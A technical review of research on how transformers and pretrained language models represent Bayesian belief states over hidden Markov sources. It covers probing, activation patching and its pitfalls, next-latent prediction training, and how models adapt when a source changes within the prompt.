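The failure at the final layer makes sense given how a transformer works. In each layer, attention at a later position reads the vectors that earlier positions had when they entered that layer. Only the output step reads a position's final vector, and it uses that vector only to make the next forecast. The final layer can therefore drop any distinction that doesn't affect this forecast, and later positions can still read it from earlier layers.

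Training did not have to produce a linear code, because the transformer with hand-chosen weights mentioned at the start solves this source without one.

### When the regime never changes

Some sources pick a regime at the start of each sequence and keep it. For example, the magician might draw one coin from a bag and keep flipping it. The belief then depends only on the number of heads and the number of flips. As evidence accumulates, the point representing the belief gets arbitrarily close to one corner, whereas in Mess3 it always stops short.

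*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) argues that for exchangeable data like these, an ideal predictor's internal vector is a sufficient statistic and therefore determines the whole posterior over the source's parameters. The next forecast alone would not determine that posterior, or how much the forecast should change after another observation. For example, the KT estimator gives heads a probability of 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after four heads and four tails, but one more head raises the probability to 0.625 in the first case and only 0.55 in the second.

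Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, worked out how the loss should fall as a predictor with the right beliefs sees more of such a sequence. Their sources used N coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. For large N, the average loss after ℓ flips is about 0.72/ℓ bits above the minimum. With a few coins, this excess eventually falls exponentially.

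The theory also predicts that the expected loss on a fair coin will rise before it falls. With three possible coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the first forecast is 0.5, which is right for the fair coin. A single head raises the forecast to 0.583, and the expected loss on the fair coin rises from 1 bit to 1.02 bits. The loss falls again as the other two coins become less probable.

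Transformers trained on these sources closely followed the predicted curves. The experiments measured loss and did not probe for head counts, so this is evidence only about the models' predictions.

### What longer training changes

If the network were converging on exact Bayesian beliefs, a probe's error should keep falling for as long as training continues. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) tested this in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* by training 16 transformers of the same design on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and measuring the probe's error throughout.

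Both the probe's error and the excess prediction loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training divided them by a roughly constant factor. The fit was loose, and the rate of improvement seems to have changed more than once. The reconstructed fractal also became sharper.

He then trained one network for 100 million steps. The probe's error fell until about 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to level off. So the representation moved closer to the Bayesian beliefs and then slightly away from them.

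One explanation is that a transformer of fixed size can't compute the exact posterior, and training converges on the best approximation it can represent. During training, the activations may pass closer to the exact beliefs than this approximation is, then settle a small, fixed distance away. The probe's error would then fall to a minimum before rising to a plateau.

Farrugia-Roberts worked out this explanation after seeing the error turn around but before it levelled off, and so correctly predicted the plateau. But a simple version of the model did not match the measured curve in detail, and the long run used only one network. The explanation fits Piotrowski and colleagues' findings on constrained updating, where the architecture limits which beliefs a layer can compute.

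These experiments varied only the length of training. Every network had about 142,000 parameters, so the effect of size on the accuracy of the beliefs is unknown. A larger network might have a smaller gap at the plateau, and checking this would be a good test of the explanation. The two trends are only correlated, so we don't know whether sharper beliefs caused the better predictions.

### Recurrent networks and stranger sources

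*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compared transformers with plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, which are gated like LSTMs. All of them learned essentially the same belief geometry for Mess3, although there is more reason to expect a belief state in a recurrent network than in a transformer. Randomly initialised networks, a stricter control than shuffling, did not show this geometry under the same probe.

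They also used two sources that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. For these sources, an exact belief over hidden states would need infinitely many probabilities, but a short vector can still summarise the past perfectly if its entries don't have to be probabilities.

One of these sources, Bloch Walk, is defined using mathematics from quantum theory, and a single quantum bit would be enough memory to generate it. Its beliefs lie in a flat disc instead of a triangle. The other source, Moon, has no finite quantum description either, but a vector of three numbers is enough to describe it. Only the mathematics is quantum, since the networks are ordinary programs and the data are ordinary symbols.

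The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to these short vectors. They compared the angles between pairs of mapped points with the angles the theory predicts. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for transformers and LSTMs on all three sources. They also tried beliefs from an approximate model that remembers only the last three symbols, but the fit was much worse on Bloch Walk and Moon, with R² between 0.36 and 0.56.

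These results show that the networks did not simply learn a classical model with hidden states and approximate the rest. That approximate model is a fairly weak alternative, though, and the experiments don't rule out every other compact summary. They do suggest looking for the smallest summary that predicts the future, which can take forms other than a distribution over named hidden states.

### Sources with several changing parts

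A belief over Mess3's three hidden states can be described with two numbers, because the third probability follows from the other two. Text has many more hidden variables. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a full belief about a realistic source would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it.

Suppose ten magicians each flip one of two coins every round, each swapping coins on their own schedule, and a clerk records the ten results as a single letter from an alphabet of 1,024. A joint belief over the 1,024 possible combinations of coins needs 1,023 numbers. But if the magicians act independently, ten separate beliefs of one number each contain the same information.

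*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network learns one joint belief over several sources or a factored belief that tracks each source separately. The training data combined the outputs of three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walk sources into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, and nothing in the data showed that a token had parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10.

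They counted how many directions in the residual stream captured 95% of the variation in the activations.

| | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| Predicted for a joint belief | 135 |
| Predicted for a factored belief | 10 |
| Network before training | about 100 |
| Network after training | 11 |

The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the whole joint belief. A network with 480 dimensions had enough room for the joint belief but still factored it. The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream, so when one Mess3 source changes regime, the network can update its belief about that source with little effect on the other four.

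Factoring can lose information. If the clerk sometimes writes down a random letter, one surprising coin result makes it more likely that the whole letter is random, which makes the other nine results less credible too. The beliefs about the ten magicians are then linked, and separate beliefs don't capture that link.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues added this kind of noise to their tokens. At every noise level, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With 20% noise, the activations stayed close to ten dimensions. With more noise, they slowly expanded into further dimensions, and the networks recovered the lost accuracy. The networks seem to represent the parts as independent at first, and to change this only under pressure from training.

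All five beliefs were also linearly decodable from every recurrent network tested. Narrow plain recurrent networks used about ten dimensions, like the transformers. In wider ones, the variation was spread more evenly across dimensions, so the number used was harder to interpret. In LSTMs, this began at smaller widths than in plain recurrent networks.

This experiment has the same limit as the one on Mess3. For each of the five sources, the belief and the forecast of that source's next output determine each other. The result is about how a network arranges its beliefs. The evidence that a network represents more than its forecast of the next output still comes mainly from Random-Random-XOR.

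Others have begun to look for the same geometry in more realistic settings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that the posterior can be read out linearly from a model trained on text with a planted variable that moves among eight states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) reports preliminary signs of belief-like simplexes in the pretrained language model Gemma-2-9B.

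### Training a transformer to form belief states

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a belief state in a transformer's final vector, so Teoh and colleagues introduced a training method called next-latent prediction (November 2025). It adds a small second network that takes the transformer's final vector at one position and the next token, and is trained to predict the transformer's final vector at the following position.

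If both kinds of prediction are perfect, the vector must be a belief state. We can compute the probabilities of the next token from the vector. For each possible next token, the small network supplies the next vector, which gives the probabilities of the token after that. Repeating this gives the probability of every possible future without using the past tokens again. Predicting the next token and predicting the next vector are the two conditions in Shalizi and Shalizi's result on recurrent summaries, and here training imposes them on a transformer.

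In the earlier example of a source that emits ACA or BCB, next-latent prediction would penalise a transformer whose vector was the same after A as after B. The vectors after AC and BC must differ for the transformer to predict the last letter, and the small network can't produce two different vectors from identical inputs.

The training loss has three terms:

1. the usual log loss on the next token;
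2. the distance between the predicted and the actual next vectors, over one or more steps ahead;
3. the divergence between the token forecasts that the predicted and actual vectors produce.

The second term treats the actual vector as a fixed target, so the transformer can't reduce this loss by making its future vectors trivially easy to predict.

One test used random taxi routes through Manhattan. In this task, a belief state should identify the current intersection and the destination. The methods compared included multi-token prediction, which trains a transformer to predict several future tokens directly.

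| | Ordinary training | Multi-token prediction | Next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Effective number of dimensions used | 160 | 58 | 53 |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

The second row is the most direct test of a belief state, since two histories that lead to the same situation should have the same predicted future. The ordinary transformer failed this test in about a third of cases, even though all the models chose legal turns every time. Next-latent prediction did only modestly better. Multi-token prediction matched next-latent prediction on detours and came close on compactness, so much of the benefit on those two measures may come from predicting further ahead, whatever the method.

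The gains were larger on problems that need planning. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% with ordinary training to 54.8% when the small network predicted one step ahead. Multi-token prediction reached 39.2% with one step, but with eight steps it reached 57.3%, close to the 58.7% for next-latent prediction. On small graphs where the model had to find the one path to a given node, next-latent prediction was the only method to solve close to 100% of problems in all three layouts.

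Teoh and colleagues also froze models trained on short children's stories and fitted linear probes to predict later tokens from the current vector. Probes on the next-latent model predicted the next token about as accurately as probes on the ordinary model, and predicted later tokens, up to 20 positions ahead, more accurately. We would expect this if the final vector held more of the belief state. None of the tests compared the vectors with an exact posterior. They also didn't include a regime change within a sequence, so we don't know whether this training would speed up adaptation to one.

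For general language modelling, the benefit was small. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks was 59.2% with two-step next-latent prediction and 58.8% with ordinary training. Next-token prediction got slightly worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 10.52 to 10.88. The clearest practical gain was in speed. Text generation was up to 3.3 times faster because the small network can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once.

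## Does the network use the belief that a probe can read?

To test whether a network uses a belief, a researcher edits the belief and compares the new output with the exact forecast for the edited value. For the magician's two coins with a hazard rate of 0.05, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

0.23 + 0.54 × (belief in coin A).

After a long run of heads, the belief in coin A is 0.983 and the forecast for heads is 0.761. If the network uses this belief, an edit that lowers it to 0.164 should lower the forecast to 0.319. If the forecast stays near 0.761, the edit did not change whatever controls the output. If the forecast falls to 0.6 or 0.1 instead, the edited values affect the output, but not in the way a belief in coin A should.

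### Ways to edit a belief

The standard tool is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies activations from one run (the donor) into the same place in the other (the recipient), and lets the recipient run continue. Let a be the recipient's activation vector and a′ the donor's.

- A *full patch* replaces a with a′. It copies everything stored at that layer and position, including information unrelated to the belief.
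- A *subspace patch* copies only the part of a′ that lies along chosen directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the new vector is a + UUᵀ(a′ − a).
- A *probe-inverse patch* makes the smallest change to a that brings a probe's reading to the desired value. For a probe with one weight vector w, raising the reading by δ means adding δw/|w|².

A researcher can take the directions for a subspace patch from a probe or learn them by *distributed alignment search* (DAS). As Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, DAS patches along trial directions, compares the output with the one the theory predicts, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe, which is trained to read the belief, DAS selects directions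 by how editing them changes the output.

### A probe that reads well and steers badly

Shai and colleagues used a linear probe, with no penalty on its weights, to read beliefs from their Mess3 transformer. Emneby and colleagues tested whether that kind of probe finds directions that control the same network's output. They ran the network on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols and recorded the last position's vector after the final normalisation step, just before the network computes its forecast.

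They compared the ordinary probe with DAS and with a *ridge* probe, which minimises the squared reading error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. They then steered the network from beliefs near each corner of the triangle towards 496 target beliefs spread evenly over the triangle. The *intervention loss* is the squared distance between the steered forecast and the exact forecast for the target belief.

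| Directions from | Error in reading the belief | Intervention loss | Variance of the activations along them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge probe (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 |

The ordinary probe's reading error was 42 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was 110 times larger. Steering with it had almost no effect on the forecast. The ordinary probe still read the belief about ten times more accurately on held-out sequences, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. It also reproduced the triangle almost perfectly, while the other two methods visibly distorted it. Reproducing the belief geometry accurately therefore does not show which directions the network uses.

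The ridge and DAS directions, found in the same vectors, did steer the forecast roughly in line with the exact calculation. So the failure shows a problem with the ordinary probe's directions, and the network may still use a belief.

It is less clear how much we can learn about belief from the two successes. The network only has to convert this vector into probabilities, and Mess3's correct forecasts are a shrunken copy of the beliefs, so any network that predicts well must have directions here that move the forecast in this way. A harder test would be to edit an earlier layer and check the forecasts several symbols later. Another would be to use Random-Random-XOR, where different beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

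### Why quiet directions dominate the ordinary probe

The ordinary probe put most of its weight on directions along which the activations hardly vary, because of a standard weakness of regression. The *principal components* of the activations are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated, so we can find the best weight for each component separately.

Let zⱼ be the coordinate of activation j along one component and fⱼ the value to be read, such as the belief in one state, both measured from their averages. The ridge probe chooses the weight w that minimises Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives, for n activations,

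w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n).

The ordinary probe has λ = 0, so its weight is the covariance divided by the variance. If the variance is tiny, even a tiny covariance can produce a huge weight. The following invented example has one high-variance component and one low-variance component.

| | Loud component | Quiet component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5 | 0.00000001 |
| Covariance with the belief | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
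| Weight with no penalty | 0.1 | 100 |
| Weight with λ/n = 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If the belief has a standard deviation of 0.3, the quiet component accounts for about 0.1% of the belief's variation. Yet without a penalty, the probe's weight on the quiet component is a thousand times larger than its weight on the loud one. A probe-inverse patch that raises the reading by 0.3 then adds 0.003 along the quiet component and 0.000003 along the loud one. With the penalty, the patch adds 3 along the loud component, enough to matter if the network uses that component.

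When researchers fit a probe to a sample of n inputs, even an unrelated component will usually have a small covariance with the target by chance. Its typical size is σ_zσ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the component's variance gives a weight of σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero. Sampling can't explain the Mess3 result, because the data included every sequence up to the maximum length, and Emneby and colleagues don't establish where the small covariances come from. A single component accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and its variance, about 10⁻¹⁸, is so small that it could be rounding error.

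As the ridge penalty λ grows, the intervention loss falls and then rises again, while the reading error only rises. Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen penalties and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. They fitted each probe only to read the belief, but used the results of edits to choose among them. The selected probe's plane was within 29 degrees of the plane DAS found, whereas the ordinary probe's was almost perpendicular to it.

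They found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, a pretrained language model, using the birth years of people born in the twentieth century. They copied one direction from the activations for one person's name to those for another's, and measured how far the predicted decade moved towards the first person's. Copying the ordinary probe's direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as making no edit. The loss was 7.1 for ridge and 6.4 for DAS, so even the best direction gave only partial control. On this task, held-out data did reveal a problem with the ordinary probe, whose reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

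### How well language models predict hidden Markov models

The Mess3 network was trained on only one source, so its weights could store that source's parameters. A pretrained language model prompted with a sequence from an unfamiliar hidden Markov model has to infer the parameters as well as the hidden state.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 settings, with prompts of up to 2,048 symbols. Accuracy generally rose with prompt length and then levelled off. It came close to the accuracy of a reference method given the true parameters when the source was fairly predictable and *mixed* fast, meaning that old observations soon stopped giving information about the current state. At a given level of randomness, the number of hidden states didn't affect how quickly the models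 approached the reference's accuracy. The reference method used the single most likely path of hidden states, which isn't quite optimal, because the exact filter averages over all the states.

The usual measure of mixing is λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. For the magician's coins with hazard rate h, λ₂ equals 1 − 2h. A hazard rate of 0.05 gives 0.9, which counts as slow mixing, and a rate of 0.25 gives 0.5.

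Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the forecasts of 12 pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with those of the exact filter. They used 75 hidden Markov models, each with four states and two, four or eight symbols, and averaged the results for each one over 4,096 sequences. The pretrained models' forecasts generally approached the exact ones as the prompt grew to 4,096 symbols.

The Qwen models did so most consistently. The OLMo models got worse with prompts of about 1,000 symbols or more, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped sharply at 4,096. When the source produced one letter over and over, most models failed to keep predicting it, probably because they were trained on ordinary text. Among the other sources, Qwen3-8B's remaining gap showed no clear relationship with randomness.

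They also compared the language models' forecasts with those of four kinds of algorithm that learn from the prompt.

| Algorithm | How it makes a forecast |
|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly refits the transition and emission probabilities, then runs the exact filter |
| Spectral | Counts single symbols, neighbouring pairs and triples, and uses the counts to build matrices that update a belief-like vector |
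| Linear n-gram | Adds up a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols, with weights fitted to the prompt |
| Non-linear n-gram | Learns a forecast for each combination of the last n symbols |

None of the candidate methods matched the language models on every source and at every prompt length. Dai and colleagues rule out Baum–Welch because it forecast well even from very short prompts, which the language models did not. This doesn't rule out Bayesian inference more generally. They gave Baum–Welch the number of hidden states, whereas a language model starts without even the information that the symbols come from a hidden Markov model. Exact Bayesian inference with a similarly broad prior would also forecast poorly from very short prompts.

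### Patching the belief in a language model

Dai and colleagues probed and patched Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and activation vectors of 2,048 numbers, to see what a language model computes on these sources. In the main experiments, their probe read only the first eight principal components and had a ridge penalty, both of which help it avoid directions in which the activations vary little. For the patches, they used 1,024 pairs of histories whose most probable hidden states differed, and edited the activations at the last position. A patch succeeded if the model's most probable next symbol became the one the exact filter predicts from the donor's history.

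They focused on two sources, each with four states and four symbols. The slow-mixing source had λ₂ = 0.9 and noisy symbols, so a good forecast needs evidence from many steps. The fast-mixing source had λ₂ = 0.5 and clearer symbols. Its latest symbol nearly identifies the hidden state, so a *bigram* predictor, which uses only the latest symbol, is almost optimal.

In the late layers, full, subspace and probe-inverse patches all steered the output on both sources. On the slow-mixing source, the probe read the belief well in layers 0 to 2, but patching those layers did not steer the output, even when the patch replaced the whole vector.

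The likely reason is that a patch at one position leaves the earlier positions unchanged, so attention in later layers can still retrieve evidence from the recipient's own history. On the fast-mixing source, the latest symbol carries most of the evidence, so replacing it is enough.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Dai and colleagues patched only positions before the last one. Patching one of them had little effect, but patching the four to six positions just before the last often transferred the donor's forecast when the symbols were noisy, particularly in later layers.

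The late-layer successes are weaker evidence than they look. A full patch at the end of the last layer makes the output identical to the donor's, whatever the vector contains. With four states and four symbols, the belief and the forecast usually determine each other, so even a probe-inverse patch may only be editing a forecast. Dai and colleagues report that late-layer vectors already favour the symbols the source can produce. They also tested sources with two symbols, where different beliefs can share a forecast, but they still scored only the prediction of the next symbol.

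Probing and patching also gave different results for the bigram predictor. Its forecast was easy to decode on both sources. Patching it steered the output nearly as well as patching the exact belief did on the fast-mixing source, but had essentially no effect on the slow-mixing source. Qwen seems to rely on the latest symbol alone only on sources where doing so predicts well.

In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the exact belief accurately, but every kind of patch failed, including the full patch. A full patch at the end of the last layer reproduces the donor's output, so its failure there means that OLMo's own forecasts did not follow the exact filter even without an edit, and made poor use of the belief that the probe could read.

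### What a finite window implies after a change

Dai and colleagues found that patching the forecast of a linear n-gram with a four-symbol window had a stronger effect across the two sources than patching any other candidate they tried. They conclude that language models approximate the exact filter with finite-window statistics, even when using older evidence would reduce the loss.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward this conclusion. It scores each candidate by whether the patched output agrees with that candidate's own prediction, which gives an advantage to any candidate whose forecasts already resemble Qwen's. On the slow-mixing source, Qwen's forecasts matched the linear n-gram's from position 64, while the bigram and spectral methods were still behind at position 4,096.

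They also found a finite window in a one-layer transformer trained on a single source with three states. Its attention fell mostly on the last six symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor for that window. But a single attention layer can only add up separate contributions, so this result is weak evidence about a model with 28 layers.

A more direct test would use histories with the same recent symbols and different older ones. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 and the magician's last four flips were heads, tails, tails, heads.

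| What came before these four flips | Exact belief in coin A | Exact forecast of heads | Best forecast from four flips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a long run of heads | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| a long run of tails | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

A predictor limited to the last four flips has to give the same forecast in both cases, but the exact filter does not. A language model's forecasts on such pairs would show whether older evidence still affects its predictions.

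If the source switches between hidden states while its parameters stay the same, a four-symbol window contains no symbols from the old regime four steps after the switch. The predictor therefore recovers quickly, but its forecasts are less stable because it doesn't use older evidence.

If the rules themselves change, recovery can be slow despite the short window. The window limits which symbols the forecast uses as context, but the n-gram methods fit their weights to the whole prompt. Suppose the window is a single symbol, and each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 for 1,000 steps, then with probability 0.1. A predictor that estimates this probability from all the data still puts it at 0.83 after 100 steps of the new regime, and takes 1,000 steps to get down to 0.5.

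The linear n-gram used in the patching experiments is fitted to all past steps equally, but Dai and colleagues also tested versions that update their weights by gradient descent after each symbol, which can favour recent data. Their sources kept the same parameters throughout, so we can't tell from the experiments which version better describes a language model after the source's rules change.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

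A patch can create a combination of values that the network never produces by itself. In Mess3, for instance, the exact belief in state B is never above 0.57 right after the symbol A. If a patch raises it to 0.9 while the rest of the vector still encodes A as the last symbol, no input could have produced the resulting vector. Emneby and colleagues kept their target beliefs inside the triangle, but an even grid includes many points that no history reaches.

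Grant and colleagues show that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc, and a patch combines the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another. The new point can lie outside the disc, up to 1.41 radii from the centre. They also tested three common editing methods, including a version of DAS, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

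An intervention can produce activations that differ from those on normal inputs. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it may activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change the output as if it had changed a feature, even though one of the patched directions has no effect on the output in normal use.

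Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the risk by planting such pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways had no effect on any test prompt, but certain edits activated them. The researchers switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them. For the kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal activity, DAS trained on the altered models relied mainly on those pathways in 81–100% of its successes on a task about gendered pronouns.

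One test for these cases limited later neurons to the range they have on natural inputs and checked how much of the edit's effect remained. It worked well unless the planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far the edited vector lies from natural ones did not identify these cases, and on the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural vector did worse than chance.

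These figures don't measure how common such pathways are in ordinary networks, because Liu and Chen built those pathways in. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

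DAS can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole vector does. In one model's sentiment task, patching the learned direction had three times the effect of changing the entire input. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole vector, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to reach a target effect rather than to maximize the effect. In a test of belief, the exact forecast is a natural target, and Emneby and colleagues trained their version of DAS to match it.

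### Controls for a convincing test

A researcher who wants to show that a network uses a belief should include several controls.

- Fit the same probe to an untrained network and to the last few symbols. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on three hidden Markov models with increasingly noisy symbols. Untrained networks yielded the belief about as accurately as trained ones, and the last four symbols did as well or better. Untrained networks failed a similar check in the experiments by Riechers, Elliott and Shai, so the result depends on the source and the set-up.

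- Choose the probe's penalty by its effect on the output, using one set of edits, and report the result on another. Emneby and colleagues selected and scored their ridge probe on the same edits. With only about a dozen candidates the bias is probably small, but separate sets would remove the doubt.

- Edit towards the wrong state as well. On X's noisiest source, replacing an activation with the average for the intended state reduced the distance to the correct forecast from 0.0393 to 0.0223. The average for a wrong state reduced it to 0.0228, so almost none of the improvement depended on which state the edit encoded.

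- Run the full procedure on random groups of features. When Levinson steered Gemma-2-9B along its candidate belief geometries, the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. Three groups assembled at random scored between 0.15 and 0.36, which makes most of the real scores hard to interpret.

- Report the donor's unedited forecast and the effect of a full patch. The unedited forecast shows whether the network follows the exact belief at all, which would have made the OLMo result easier to interpret. The full patch shows how much effect the network itself produces at that point, so a larger effect from a learned direction is a warning sign.

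- Use natural activations where possible, and check what the edit does to later layers. X replaced whole activations with ones from other sequences. On the clearest source, a donor that appeared to be in a different state changed the forecast 27 times as much as one that appeared to be in the same state. Whole natural vectors avoid unnatural mixtures within a layer, although they can still conflict with the recipient's earlier positions.

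- Choose histories that separate a belief from simpler summaries, such as histories with the same recent symbols or the same next forecast. Compare all the predicted probabilities with the exact ones, not just the most probable symbol.

- Follow the effect of the edit over time. After editing the belief, feed the network more symbols and compare each forecast with that of an exact filter started from the edited belief. In a transformer, the edit may have to cover several positions, because later positions can otherwise recover the old belief from the unedited ones. With a change point among the new symbols, the same test would show whether the edited belief affects how quickly the network adapts.

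## How do pretrained language models respond to a change within the prompt?

A pretrained language model can fail to detect a change in its prompt, or detect it but still give an answer influenced by old information. Streams of random numbers mostly test detection, because the prompt includes no statement that anything has changed. When one stated fact replaces another, the model can read the new fact directly, so these prompts mostly test whether it can suppress the old one.

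### A switch in a stream of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B long comma-separated lists of whole numbers. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution, rounded them and kept them between 0 and 999. The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities form a complete forecast that can be compared with the true distribution.

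When the source doesn't change, the model's forecast is at first spread over all the numbers, and it matches the true distribution after about 100 examples. Most of the numbers haven't appeared by then, so Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model's prior already favours normal distributions.

They then changed the source's mean from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers, keeping the standard deviation, or spread, at 100. The forecast's mean moved quickly to its new value. Its standard deviation jumped and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, or about 150 numbers if that count includes the commas.

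### Faster than which Bayesian?

Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an "ideal observer", a Bayesian who has to learn the mean and the spread but assumes that they never change. After n₁ numbers from the old regime and n₂ from the new one, this observer's forecast has approximately

mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂) / (n₁ + n₂) and spread = √(100² + 400² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²).

With 1,000 old numbers and 100 new ones, the mean is still 336 and the spread is 152. Llama adapted much faster, so it doesn't behave like this observer. But that doesn't make it better than Bayesian inference, because this observer assumes that the numbers can't change in this way.

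A fairer comparison is with an observer who allows for change. Suppose it assumes a hazard rate of 0.001, knows that the spread is always 100, and considers every mean from 0 to 999 equally likely for a new regime. Now suppose that the first number after the switch is 700. This is four standard deviations above the old mean, so the old regime gives it a probability of only 0.00000134, while a new regime gives it about 0.001. The odds that the regime has changed are

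(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.00000134) ≈ 0.75,

which is a probability of 43%. A second 700 raises it to 99.9%. The table compares the two observers, treating every new number as exactly 700 for the change-aware one.

| Numbers since the switch | No-change observer: mean, spread | Change-aware observer: mean, spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300, 101 | 471, 231 |
| 2 | 301, 102 | 700, 123 |
| 10 | 304, 108 | 700, 105 |
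| 100 | 336, 152 | 700, 101 |
| 1,000 | 500, 224 | 700, 101 |

Real draws vary, and a first number of 600 would raise the probability of a change to only 2%. But the result doesn't depend much on the assumed hazard rate. If the rate were one in a million, the observer would need just one more 700 to be nearly certain.

The change-aware observer's forecast also widens abruptly at the switch, so it was appropriate for Llama's to widen, but it stayed wide for longer than necessary. The forecast of an observer who also had to learn the new spread would be about 8% too wide after 20 numbers and 2% too wide after 100. So Llama seems to adapt much faster than a Bayesian observer who rules out change, and somewhat slower than one who allows for it.

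A single mechanism can explain why the mean adjusts faster than the spread. If the old regime keeps 5% of the weight in the forecast, the mean is 680, which is 95% of the way to its new value, but the spread is still 133. Any process in which the old data's influence fades will make the mean look settled first.

### Steady forgetting or a response to surprise

A model can recover from a switch without detecting it, by discounting old data at a constant rate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested this with 100 coin flips, where the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. They then found the discount factor, γ, at which exponential forgetting best fitted each model's forecasts.

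The best fit was below 1 for every model they list, and 1/(1 − γ) gives the effective window.

| Model | Base version: γ, window | Instruction-tuned version: γ, window |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88, 8 flips | 0.47, 2 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49, 2 flips | 0.31, 1.4 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69, 3 flips | 0.91, 11 flips |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but most of these windows are very short. With a γ of 0.47, the latest flip has 53% of the weight, so a single tail can move the forecast by about half its range. They also report that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but it raised γ in Mistral, one of the three pairs.

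*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) reports the same pattern in two other tasks with a change after 50 observations. In one, a loaded die began to favour a different face. In the other, the mean of a normal distribution moved from 2 to −2. The fitted γ was again below 1 for all the models, which came from the same three families.

These fits show that the models give recent data more weight, but not that they forget at a constant rate. An observer that infers change points also ignores old data after a switch, so a discounted filter fitted to its forecasts would have a γ below 1. A researcher could distinguish constant forgetting from change-point inference by fitting the discount separately before and after the switch, or by checking whether a surprising observation reduces the influence of older data more than an ordinary one does. Neither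 paper compares the models with an observer that infers change points.

The speed at which the mean shifts in the Llama experiment can also test whether a constant discount explains the results. A constant discount that leaves the old regime with 1% of the weight after 150 numbers leaves it with 10% after 75, when the mean would still be 660. If the model's mean is much closer to 700 by then, a constant discount can't explain both how quickly the mean adjusts and how slowly the spread does.

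Sarfati and colleagues also tested the model on ten blocks of 1,000 numbers that alternated between the two means. At later switches, the model adapted faster and its spread widened for a shorter time. They describe this as *meta-in-context learning*, meaning the model learns from the prompt how the source tends to change.

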